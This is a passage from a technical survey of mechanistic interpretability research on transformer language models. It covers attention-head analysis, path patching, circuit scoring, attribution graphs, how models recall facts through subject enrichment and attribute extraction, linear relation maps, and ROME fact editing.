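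Hou and colleagues also removed heads to see whether the patterns mattered. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the 10% of heads most focused on numbers of a particular rank, but hardly changed when they removed the 40% most focused on particular positions in the list. They conclude that the model follows the tree. The experiment shows that the task depends on heads sensitive to size, but any method of finding the third-smallest number would need such heads.

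The results for LLaMA, a larger model, are harder to interpret. In a true-or-false logic task with 24 statements in the prompt, the score for identifying the useful statements was 0.09, yet the model answered 86% of the questions correctly. In a set of school science questions, the score was 0.97, but accuracy was 56%. The averaged attention patterns can therefore miss statements that the model apparently uses, and the model can attend to the right statements and still answer incorrectly. Across samples of logic questions, the score for the later reasoning step correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.71) than the score for the first step did (0.27).

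### Testing a single head

To find out what a head copies, researchers examine its output-value matrix, or OV matrix, which is the matrix W in the formula for a head's output. They take the vector x at some token and calculate which words the head would promote if it gave that token all its attention:

scores = unembed(norm(x · W))

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied this test to the heads that copy "Mary" in the task with John and Mary. For each of the three main heads, the name it read was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads also attended to names but lowered their scores, so attention weights alone would not distinguish them from the copying heads.

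A head's OV matrix can also explain odd errors. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Because the head computes where to read separately from what to write, it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

A head's OV matrix shows what the head could write, and the head's direct effect on the logits shows whether that matters for a particular prompt. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a head's output with its output on a prompt with different names, but only along paths that reached the logits without passing through other heads. A few heads in the last layers had large effects.

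Attention knockout tests whether the model needs one position to read from another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it to follow subjects and relations to the last position, with results that the next section covers. Before softmax turns the attention scores into weights, the researcher sets one of them to minus infinity:

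score from "is" to "Dallas" = −∞, so the attention weight = 0

They blocked every head in several neighbouring layers at once (nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2) and measured the change in the answer's probability. If blocking layers 15 to 23 makes the answer much less probable, the model normally copies something important across that link in those layers. As with patching several layers together, the result doesn't identify a single layer.

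As a side effect, knockout increases a head's attention to the words that aren't blocked, because the weights still have to add up to one. If a head gives 0.1 of its attention to "containing", 0.6 to "Dallas" and 0.3 to "is", blocking "Dallas" changes the weights to 0.25, 0 and 0.75. The head therefore loses the information from "Dallas" and also copies more from the other two words.

Information can also take an indirect route. In "Dallas is in a state whose motto is", an earlier head could copy Texas to "state", and a later one could copy it from there to the last word. Blocking the link from the last word to "Dallas" would then have little effect. The usual motto prompt avoids this problem because no word comes between "Dallas" and the final "is". Even with that prompt, blocking this link doesn't show whether the heads copied the city, the state or the motto.

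### From single heads to a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. To find the connections, they use path patching, which changes a component's output along one route and leaves its other routes alone. Take a toy network in which component A outputs twice the input x, and component B triples the sum of A's output and x. The network adds everything up:

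output = 3(2x + x) + 2x + x = 12x

When x is 1, the final output is 12. Ordinary patching replaces A's output everywhere, and replacing it with 0 lowers the final output by 8. Path patching can separate this effect into the 6 that passes through B and the 2 that goes directly to the final output.

In a transformer, a researcher can test the route from head A to a later head B in three steps:

1. Run the original prompt and a corrupted one, and save the outputs of all heads.
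2. Rerun the original prompt with A's corrupted output and every other head fixed at its original output, and save the input that reaches B.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give B the saved input, and let the later layers compute normally.

Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers between A and B respond to the change, so their "direct" route can include MLP layers but no other heads.

Head A can affect a later head B by changing B's queries, keys or values. B forms a query at the position that is reading and a key at each position it could read from, and how well they match determines the attention weights. B then copies value vectors in proportion to these weights. Changing a query or key therefore affects where B reads, while changing a value affects what it copies.

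For the sentence about John and Mary, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the heads that copy "Mary" into the output. Four earlier heads influenced the queries of these copying heads, reducing their attention to "John". The four heads got their value inputs from other heads that detect the repetition of "John". The full circuit had 26 heads in seven groups. When the researchers removed the three main copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying.

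Testing every connection is slow. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 routes if the researcher tests query, key and value separately. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all connections from gradients. This is much faster, but the results can be wrong in the same ways as other gradient estimates.

### Scoring a circuit

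Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs the task about as well as the whole model when researchers ablate everything else.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the whole model still behave alike after researchers remove any given set of the circuit's components from both.
- **Minimality:** every component makes a difference, at least after the removal of some others.

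Suppose a researcher proposes that head A carries Texas to "is" and a group of neurons, N, looks up the motto. She also includes head D. She has missed head E, which can carry Texas if A is absent. These invented figures give the logit of "Friendship" minus that of "Industry", with every inactive component set to its average output:

| Active components | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 5.0 |
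| None | 1.0 |
| A, D and N | 4.6 |
| Whole model except A, D and N | 1.0 |
| D and N | 1.0 |
| Whole model except A | 4.8 |
| A and N | 4.6 |

Arora and colleagues use scores in which a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0:

faithfulness = (circuit − none) / (whole model − none) = (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9

completeness = (model without circuit − none) / (whole model − none) = (1 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0

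Both scores are good, although the circuit lacks E. Removing the whole circuit also removes N, and E is useless without N. The stricter test of Wang and colleagues reveals the omission, because with A removed, the circuit scores 1.0 and the model scores 4.8, a gap of 3.8. D fails the minimality test, assuming it makes no difference after other removals either. E would pass if the researcher added it, because it matters once A is removed.

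The full circuit for the John and Mary task had a logit difference 0.46 below the whole model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. It passed completeness tests with random sets of heads and with whole groups of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads that would make the circuit and the model differ, they found gaps of up to 3.09. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1 but was less complete. High faithfulness alone is therefore not a good enough reason to prefer one circuit to another.

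The 87% figure was also measured with every MLP layer intact, because Wang and colleagues ablated only heads. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. A factual recall circuit that included only heads could leave out the components most likely to store the facts.

Averaging can also make a circuit look better than it is. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on one prompt and 2 too low on another, its average is exactly right. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, avoid this by measuring the error on each example before averaging:

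proportion explained = 1 − (average error with unimportant paths patched) / (average error with all paths patched)

Researchers tested a well-known account of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, such a head promotes "athan". In a two-layer model, the simplest version of the account explained 28.2% of the effect of these heads. Adding routes through first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. The original account was roughly right about what the heads do, but it left out much of the information they use.

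An explanation should also predict something new. The circuit for John and Mary relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

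### Attribution graphs

Whole heads and MLP layers do many unrelated things, so recent circuits often use smaller units. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Its training minimises:

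loss = squared reconstruction error + penalty for active features

Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. When they replaced the model's MLP layers with it, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts.

To study one prompt more exactly, they add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run. The replacement then matches the model's output exactly on that prompt, but this is true by construction and isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

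With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

edge = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

An attribution graph shows the edges that lead from the prompt to the answer. A target feature's input is the sum of the edges that lead to it. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature might get 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from an error term, so the graph would leave a ninth of the "Texas" feature's input unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the Dallas question, which is discussed later.

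An attribution graph still needs testing in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in that model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the original model and its replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged considerably over further layers. This divergence is a particular concern for chained facts, where the first hop may affect the answer many layers later.

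Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that lets researchers outside the company make attribution graphs for open models. Users can also set features to chosen values and see how the output changes.

### Circuits made of neurons

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and researchers adopted them partly because they thought a circuit made of ordinary neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar task in which the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked components with RelP, the one-pass estimate described earlier, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features had to be about the same size.

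Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used an MLP layer's output vector instead of the activations of its hidden neurons. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output vector. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons. The output vector has no such natural units.

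Neuron circuits need no replacement network, so they have no reconstruction error. But even a small circuit can be hard to understand, since each neuron can have several unrelated functions. Neuron circuits also have many connections, and one with more than 80% faithfulness needed about 100,000.

It isn't settled whether neurons are as good as transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders beat neurons on every measure they used, but they had selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues point out that this leaves out a more direct comparison, in which the same gradient-based tracing is run on neurons instead of transcoder features. Their own main comparison was with sparse autoencoders on a fairly simple grammar task, so it doesn't show that neurons match cross-layer transcoders in general. (Whether single neurons store facts is a separate dispute.)

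### What the graphs miss

Attribution graphs don't show why a head attends to one position and not another, because they keep the attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the head found it by matching the word "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

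RelP also fixes the attention weights, so the neuron circuits don't explain them either. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to explain attention weights through pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to.

Another gap in transcoder graphs is that they don't explain where their error terms come from. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Graphs also normally omit inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on those features having been switched off.

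A cross-layer transcoder can hide steps in a model's computation even when it reproduces their results correctly. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced this to a single early step. This makes the graph easier to read, but it could mislead a researcher about when the model identifies Denmark.

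Finally, researchers have to prune the graphs, which can contain millions of edges. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55. The share of important inputs that came from features still in the graph fell from 0.87 to 0.70. (They call this share "completeness" too, but it isn't the test of a circuit described above.)

Pruning can remove an entire route if many components each contribute a little to it. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept only neurons responsible for at least 0.5% of the total score they were explaining. If a hundred neurons each contributed 0.4%, this rule would discard all of them, although together they would account for 40%. A shortcut through a few strong neurons would remain and look like the whole explanation. Researchers can check for this by ablating all the discarded neurons together and seeing whether the answer changes.

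## How one fact is recalled

A language model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" has to find the sport in its weights, because the prompt doesn't mention it. Experiments with the methods described so far have led to a four-step account of how the model does this:

1. Attention heads in early layers copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that the vector there represents the whole name.
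2. MLP layers at "Jordan" add many of the player's attributes to that vector, such as basketball, Chicago and the NBA. Researchers call this subject enrichment.
3. Attention heads at the final word, "of", copy the information that the prompt asks for a sport.
4. Later heads at "of" read from "Jordan" and copy the attribute that fits the request. This is attribute extraction.

The model can't limit the second step to Jordan's sport, because "Jordan" comes before the words that show which fact is needed. Looking up everything at once can be useful, since any fact about him could help predict the words that follow.

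Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, a philosophical paper, explains how a single MLP layer could recognise the name and look up the facts. Suppose the vector at "Jordan" contains one unit of a "Michael" direction and one unit of a "Jordan" direction, and that a neuron responds as follows (invented figures):

activation = amount of "Michael" + amount of "Jordan" − 1.5, or 0 if the result is negative

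The activation is 0.5 for Michael Jordan. It is 0 for Michael Jackson and for the country of Jordan, because each supplies only one unit. When the neuron is active, it adds a vector that points towards basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Beckmann presents this as an idealised picture, since superposition would spread the associations over many neurons. (Which weights actually hold the attributes is the subject of the next section, which also describes a neuron-level study of athletes' sports.)

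### The experiments behind the account

The account comes mainly from the 2023 study in which Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout. They studied GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, and a 48-layer version of GPT-2. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The request for a sport therefore seems to reach the last position before the information about Jordan does.

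Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to facts, because the subject is often at the start of the prompt and blocking the first token lowers the answer's probability whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%, and the effect still had a clear peak. The subject's last token mattered most. The model usually kept its prediction when this was the only subject token the prompt's last position could attend to, but the probability typically fell by at least half when a different subject token was the only one visible.

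To find out what the vector at that token contained, they applied the logit lens and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They counted how many of these, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average embedding of the subject's tokens, before any layer had processed them, the share was about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

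This measures factual knowledge only roughly, because each subject had more than a thousand acceptable tokens. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so some of what the model adds at a name is evidently loose association.

The evidence that MLP layers do the adding is stronger. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when attention layers were switched off instead.

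To study the extraction step, Geva and colleagues translated the output of each attention layer at the last position into tokens and checked whether the model's eventual answer ranked first among them. It did in at least one layer for 68% of prompts in GPT-2 and 77% in GPT-J, compared with 31% and 41% for MLP layers. Attention layers therefore usually extract the answer, but many prompts don't show this pattern.

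When the attention heads extracted the answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were doing more than passing on the most prominent attribute. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when the attention layers received an early version of the subject's vector.

### A second lookup after the name

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that MLP layers are also important at token positions after the subject. They analysed 889 prompts of the form "Mozart's mother is" in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answer.

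As expected, at "Mozart's" the logit for his mother, Maria, was no higher than the logit for his father, Leopold. The two logits began to diverge only at the later words, once information about Mozart had reached those positions.

Yu and colleagues divide recall into four stages. First, MLP layers add features of Mozart at the name. Second, attention heads extract information from these features. Third, MLP layers process the extracted information again at "mother" and at the last word. Fourth, attention and MLP layers together produce "Maria". The weights that turn "Mozart" into features of Mozart are mostly in layers 7 to 20, and the weights that turn these features and "mother" into "Maria" are mostly in layers 20 to 31.

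On Yu and colleagues' account, the later layers hold part of the knowledge themselves, rather than only choosing from a list of attributes in the enriched vector. This difference matters for two-hop questions. Most of their evidence comes from calculated contributions rather than from removing neurons. They also patched whole layers, which confirmed that the name, the relation and the last word all mattered, but couldn't show what individual neurons do.

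### Adding up weak evidence

*Summing Up the Facts* found that in Pythia-2.8B, an open model, several components each contribute some evidence, and the right answer gets the highest total. The original account suggests a more selective process, in which an attention head uses a signal that a sport is needed to pick out the right one.

Some heads read mainly from the subject. One of them promotes "basketball" whenever it reads from Michael Jordan, even if the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Others read mainly from the relation and promote many sports, largely regardless of who the player is. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last word also promote sports in general, without promoting the correct one more than the others.

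Here is how two weak signals can give a clear answer (all figures invented):

| Contribution to the logit of | basketball | Chicago | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that read the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only possible tokens, the subject heads alone would give "basketball" and "Chicago" a probability of 47% each. With both groups of heads, the probability of "basketball" rises to 79%. Neither group needs to compute which fact about Jordan is a sport.

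The model's highest-ranked wrong answers fit this pattern. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top token was "France", followed by "Belgium" and then "Paris". Belgium is a country unconnected to the tower, and Paris is the city where the tower stands rather than the country.

Addition also helps explain why earlier circuit studies missed part of the process. The relation heads contribute 2 − 2 = 0 to the logit of "basketball" minus that of "tennis", although the model could not rule out "Chicago" without them. The John and Mary study measured such a difference, so it explained how GPT-2 chooses between the two names but not why it predicts a name at all.

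The same mechanism could partly explain the reversal curse. Training on "A is B" strengthens a route that enriches A and extracts B from it. That route does not start from B, so the model may be unable to answer the reverse question.

The study was limited to 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, and it counted a fact as known if the right answer was anywhere in the model's top ten tokens. A head counted as a subject head if its contribution from the subject was more than ten times its contribution from the relation, a threshold the paper calls somewhat arbitrary. The study also didn't measure how much of the model's performance depends on each mechanism. Similar heads exist in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The results show that additive recall happens, but not that every fact is recalled this way.

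### Relations as linear maps

If the vector at "Jordan" already contains his sport, a simple operation might be enough to read it out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one matrix per relation could replace everything the model does between the subject's vector and its answer:

o ≈ β · W · s + b

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. W is the Jacobian of o with respect to s, averaged over eight examples of the relation, and b is the average difference between o and Ws. Because W gets the direction of change roughly right but underestimates its size, the method multiplies W by a constant β. The matrix for "plays the sport of" should then map Michael Jordan to basketball and Roger Federer to tennis, and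 should also work for athletes who were not among the eight examples.

They tried this on 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, using only facts that the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It failed badly on others, such as the chief executives of companies. GPT-J correctly named them for 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The model evidently recalls those names in a more complicated way.

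To test whether the model uses what the map captures, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. Miles Davis played the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar, so they calculated the change to the vector for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar":

change in s = W⁻¹ · (o for Cat Stevens − o for Miles Davis)

In practice they used an approximate inverse, since an exact one would amplify noise. Such edits usually worked for relations whose maps predicted the model's answers well. The correlation was 0.84 when they chose the settings to suit editing. This is good evidence that the map captures something the model uses.

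The map for "plays the sport of" worked on vectors from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers discard information about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. To test this, they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the name. The map then kept improving in later layers, which is consistent with their explanation.

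The maps can also recover a fact that the model doesn't state. In one test, prompts repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking for the fact. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time, but the relevant map, applied to the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. The lookup had often succeeded even though the prompt had led the model to output a false answer.

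In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, also has good maps for some relations and not others. The map for a country's capital matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a person's father. The researchers think the difference depends largely on how readily a name evokes the answer.

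To check this, they built a lens from prompts like "Michael Jordan is known for", which mention no particular relation, and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to each factual question. Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated with the linear map's success (0.74). Such prompts are more likely to bring up a basketball player's sport than a person's father, because few people are known for who their father is.

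The number of possible answers also affects how well a map does. A map for the gender of a first name can do well even if gender isn't prominent in the vector, because there are only two possible words, compared with hundreds of possible names in a map for fathers.

Some high scores mean very little, because the test checks only the first token of the answer. When asked which university a person attended, OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always produced "University" would match OLMo's first token 59% of the time without containing any facts about them.

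### Familiar and unfamiliar names

If the prompt is about a basketball player who doesn't exist, the model has nothing to extract from the name. The heads that read "plays the sport of" should still promote the names of sports, though, so the model can easily produce a plausible answer unless some other signal stops it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features at the last token of the name that were active for one group but not the other:

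score for "known" = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*, and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine".

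Ferrando and colleagues then strengthened these features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. The model had previously declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about him. Overall, though, strengthening the "known" feature reduced the number of refusals only slightly.

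The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own, so they may have pushed the model into states it never normally reaches. A second experiment avoided this problem by altering the weights so that no component could write the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The signals also affect recall. Heads that extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" signal to a known name reduced this attention, so the last position received less information about the subject. The signal can therefore interfere with the recall of a stored fact.

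Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a question activates features that lead the model to decline to answer. Features for familiar people suppress those features. The model's output was that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it answered that Batkin played chess.

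This mechanism can fail without any intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. They suggest that the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of Karpathy's papers, so it guessed a paper from the right field.

A signal that a person is familiar to the model doesn't show that the model can recall a particular fact about them. Ferrando and colleagues count a player as known if the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets all the others wrong. They also looked for features that predicted a wrong answer before the model had written it. The best one scored 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so it would miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

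### Where the account is less certain

The general order of events is well supported. A model adds information about a subject at the subject's last token, and attention heads later carry some of it to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found this using knockout experiments in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and Ferrando and colleagues found a similar sequence using activation patching in Gemma 2.

MLP layers may not play the main part in every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effects on recall. But in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had larger effects, concentrated around the fourth layer.

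Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts in early attention layers, but their results don't establish this. Early attention also joins "Michael" to "Jordan", so disrupting it could prevent recall even if every fact were stored in the MLP layers. Their first experiment corrupted the subject with noise, which can disrupt other mechanisms too. In their second, cutting off the early attention layers had only a small effect in Qwen. In a third, they zeroed the output of five layers at a time, and the results again pointed to attention. The difference between model families is probably real, but it could come from how the models put names together. The four models they discuss in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

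Word order is another source of doubt. In "The sport played by Michael Jordan is", the request comes before the name, so attention heads can copy it to "Jordan" in the early layers, and the model could then look up only his sport. Geva and colleagues separated their prompts by word order and found that information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers either way. This shows when the information leaves the subject's position, but not whether the vector there held all the subject's attributes or only the requested one. Comparing the vectors at "Jordan" after "The sport played by" and "The birthplace of" would test this more directly. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Valer and colleagues that the linearity of a relation varies with its phrasing.

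The main recall experiments favour well-known subjects because they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, or nearly so. In the dataset used by Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J answered 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples correctly, so more than half the facts were excluded from the results. Recall may work differently for people who rarely appear in the training data. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo confused obscure actors with other entities that shared their last name, which suggests that the lookup can start from the surname alone when the full name is too rare.

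Apart from the work on Claude, the main experiments described here used English prompts and models with 1 to 9 billion weights. A model with more layers could repeat the lookup at several positions. In a language that puts the subject near the end of the sentence, the request would often come first, as in the reversed prompt about Jordan.

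## Where facts are stored

The facts that a model adds at a subject's name must come from its weights. The MLP layers are the most likely source, because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights and seem to add most of these facts. Researchers have tried to trace the facts to certain layers and then to single neurons, and they have disagreed about both.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

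Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each MLP layer as a memory. In their terms, each neuron *u* has a key k(*u*), the pattern it responds to, and a value v(*u*), the vector it adds to the residual stream. If the incoming vector matches three keys by 2, 0.5 and −1, the layer outputs 2 · v(1) + 0.5 · v(2), leaving out the third value because negative matches count as zero. Every MLP layer of this type works that way, so evidence that a layer stores anything has to come from what its keys and values correspond to.

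Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most. A graduate student looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron. In lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In upper layers, they were more likely to share a topic, such as television shows.

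Multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix ranks the words in the vocabulary by how strongly the value promotes them. One value ranked "each" first, and "each" was the next word in 68% of the 50 passages that activated its neuron most. But a value's top word was the next word of the neuron's strongest passage for at most about 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, and for almost none in the lower ten. Random guessing would succeed 0.0004% of the time, so the values do contain information about the next word, but most neurons do not simply map a phrase to its next word.

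The original evidence for key-value memories already counted against the idea that each neuron stores one fact. Single neurons seldom determined a layer's output. A typical passage activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value vector. Student annotators also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron.

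### Tracing facts to the middle layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers that matter for facts, using the version of activation patching that adds noise to the subject and then restores parts of the clean run. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

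In a further test, they restored the vector but held the MLP layers at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one from a higher layer worked almost as well as before. Freezing the attention layers did not produce this difference. The answer therefore depends on how MLP layers in the middle of the model process the name.

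Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at its last token. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could hold a given fact equally well. If so, it would be odd to speak of the layer where a fact is stored. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak at these middle layers nearly disappeared when they swapped subjects instead of adding noise, so its sharpness is also in doubt.

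### Rewriting a fact

If a middle layer stores facts, changing its weights should change a fact. Meng and colleagues developed a method for this called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It alters the layer's second weight matrix W, which turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the method goes through three steps:

1. Record the layer's neuron activations at "Needle" after 50 short random texts and average them. This average, k\*, serves as the key for the Space Needle.
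2. Search for an output vector v\* that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change W so that the key k\* produces v\*:

new W = W + (v\* − W k\*) · (C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k\*)ᵀ k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the output the researchers want for the Space Needle and the layer's current output. The rest of the formula applies this difference in full to the key k\* and as little as possible to the keys the layer already handles. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which activations tend to occur together. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a key with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to k\* receives a tenth of the change, and a perpendicular key receives none.

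In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's score is not evidence for the theory behind it. A better test is whether the edit also works with other phrasings and leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged. Meng and colleagues report that ROME did both on a set of deliberately false facts, while each rival method did badly at one or the other. This shows that a middle MLP layer can hold a fact about one subject in a form that works across different phrasings, but it doesn't show whether the original fact was stored in that layer.

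### Does a successful edit locate the fact?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared tracing and editing on each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9 of this 28-layer model, but tracing placed many facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 did not work better for the facts that tracing placed there, although they should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

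Part of the explanation may be that the edits nearly always worked. They achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at the other layers tested except the last. That leaves few failures for tracing to predict, although the result also held with other measures of success, other models and other editing methods. But if editing layer 1 or layer 21 would have worked nearly as well, success at layer 6 doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

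A variant of the experiment, called Fact Forcing, was designed to favor tracing. It added noise to the subject and edited the weights so that the model still produced the true answer, which closely resembles what tracing does. In this variant, tracing results were related to edit success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

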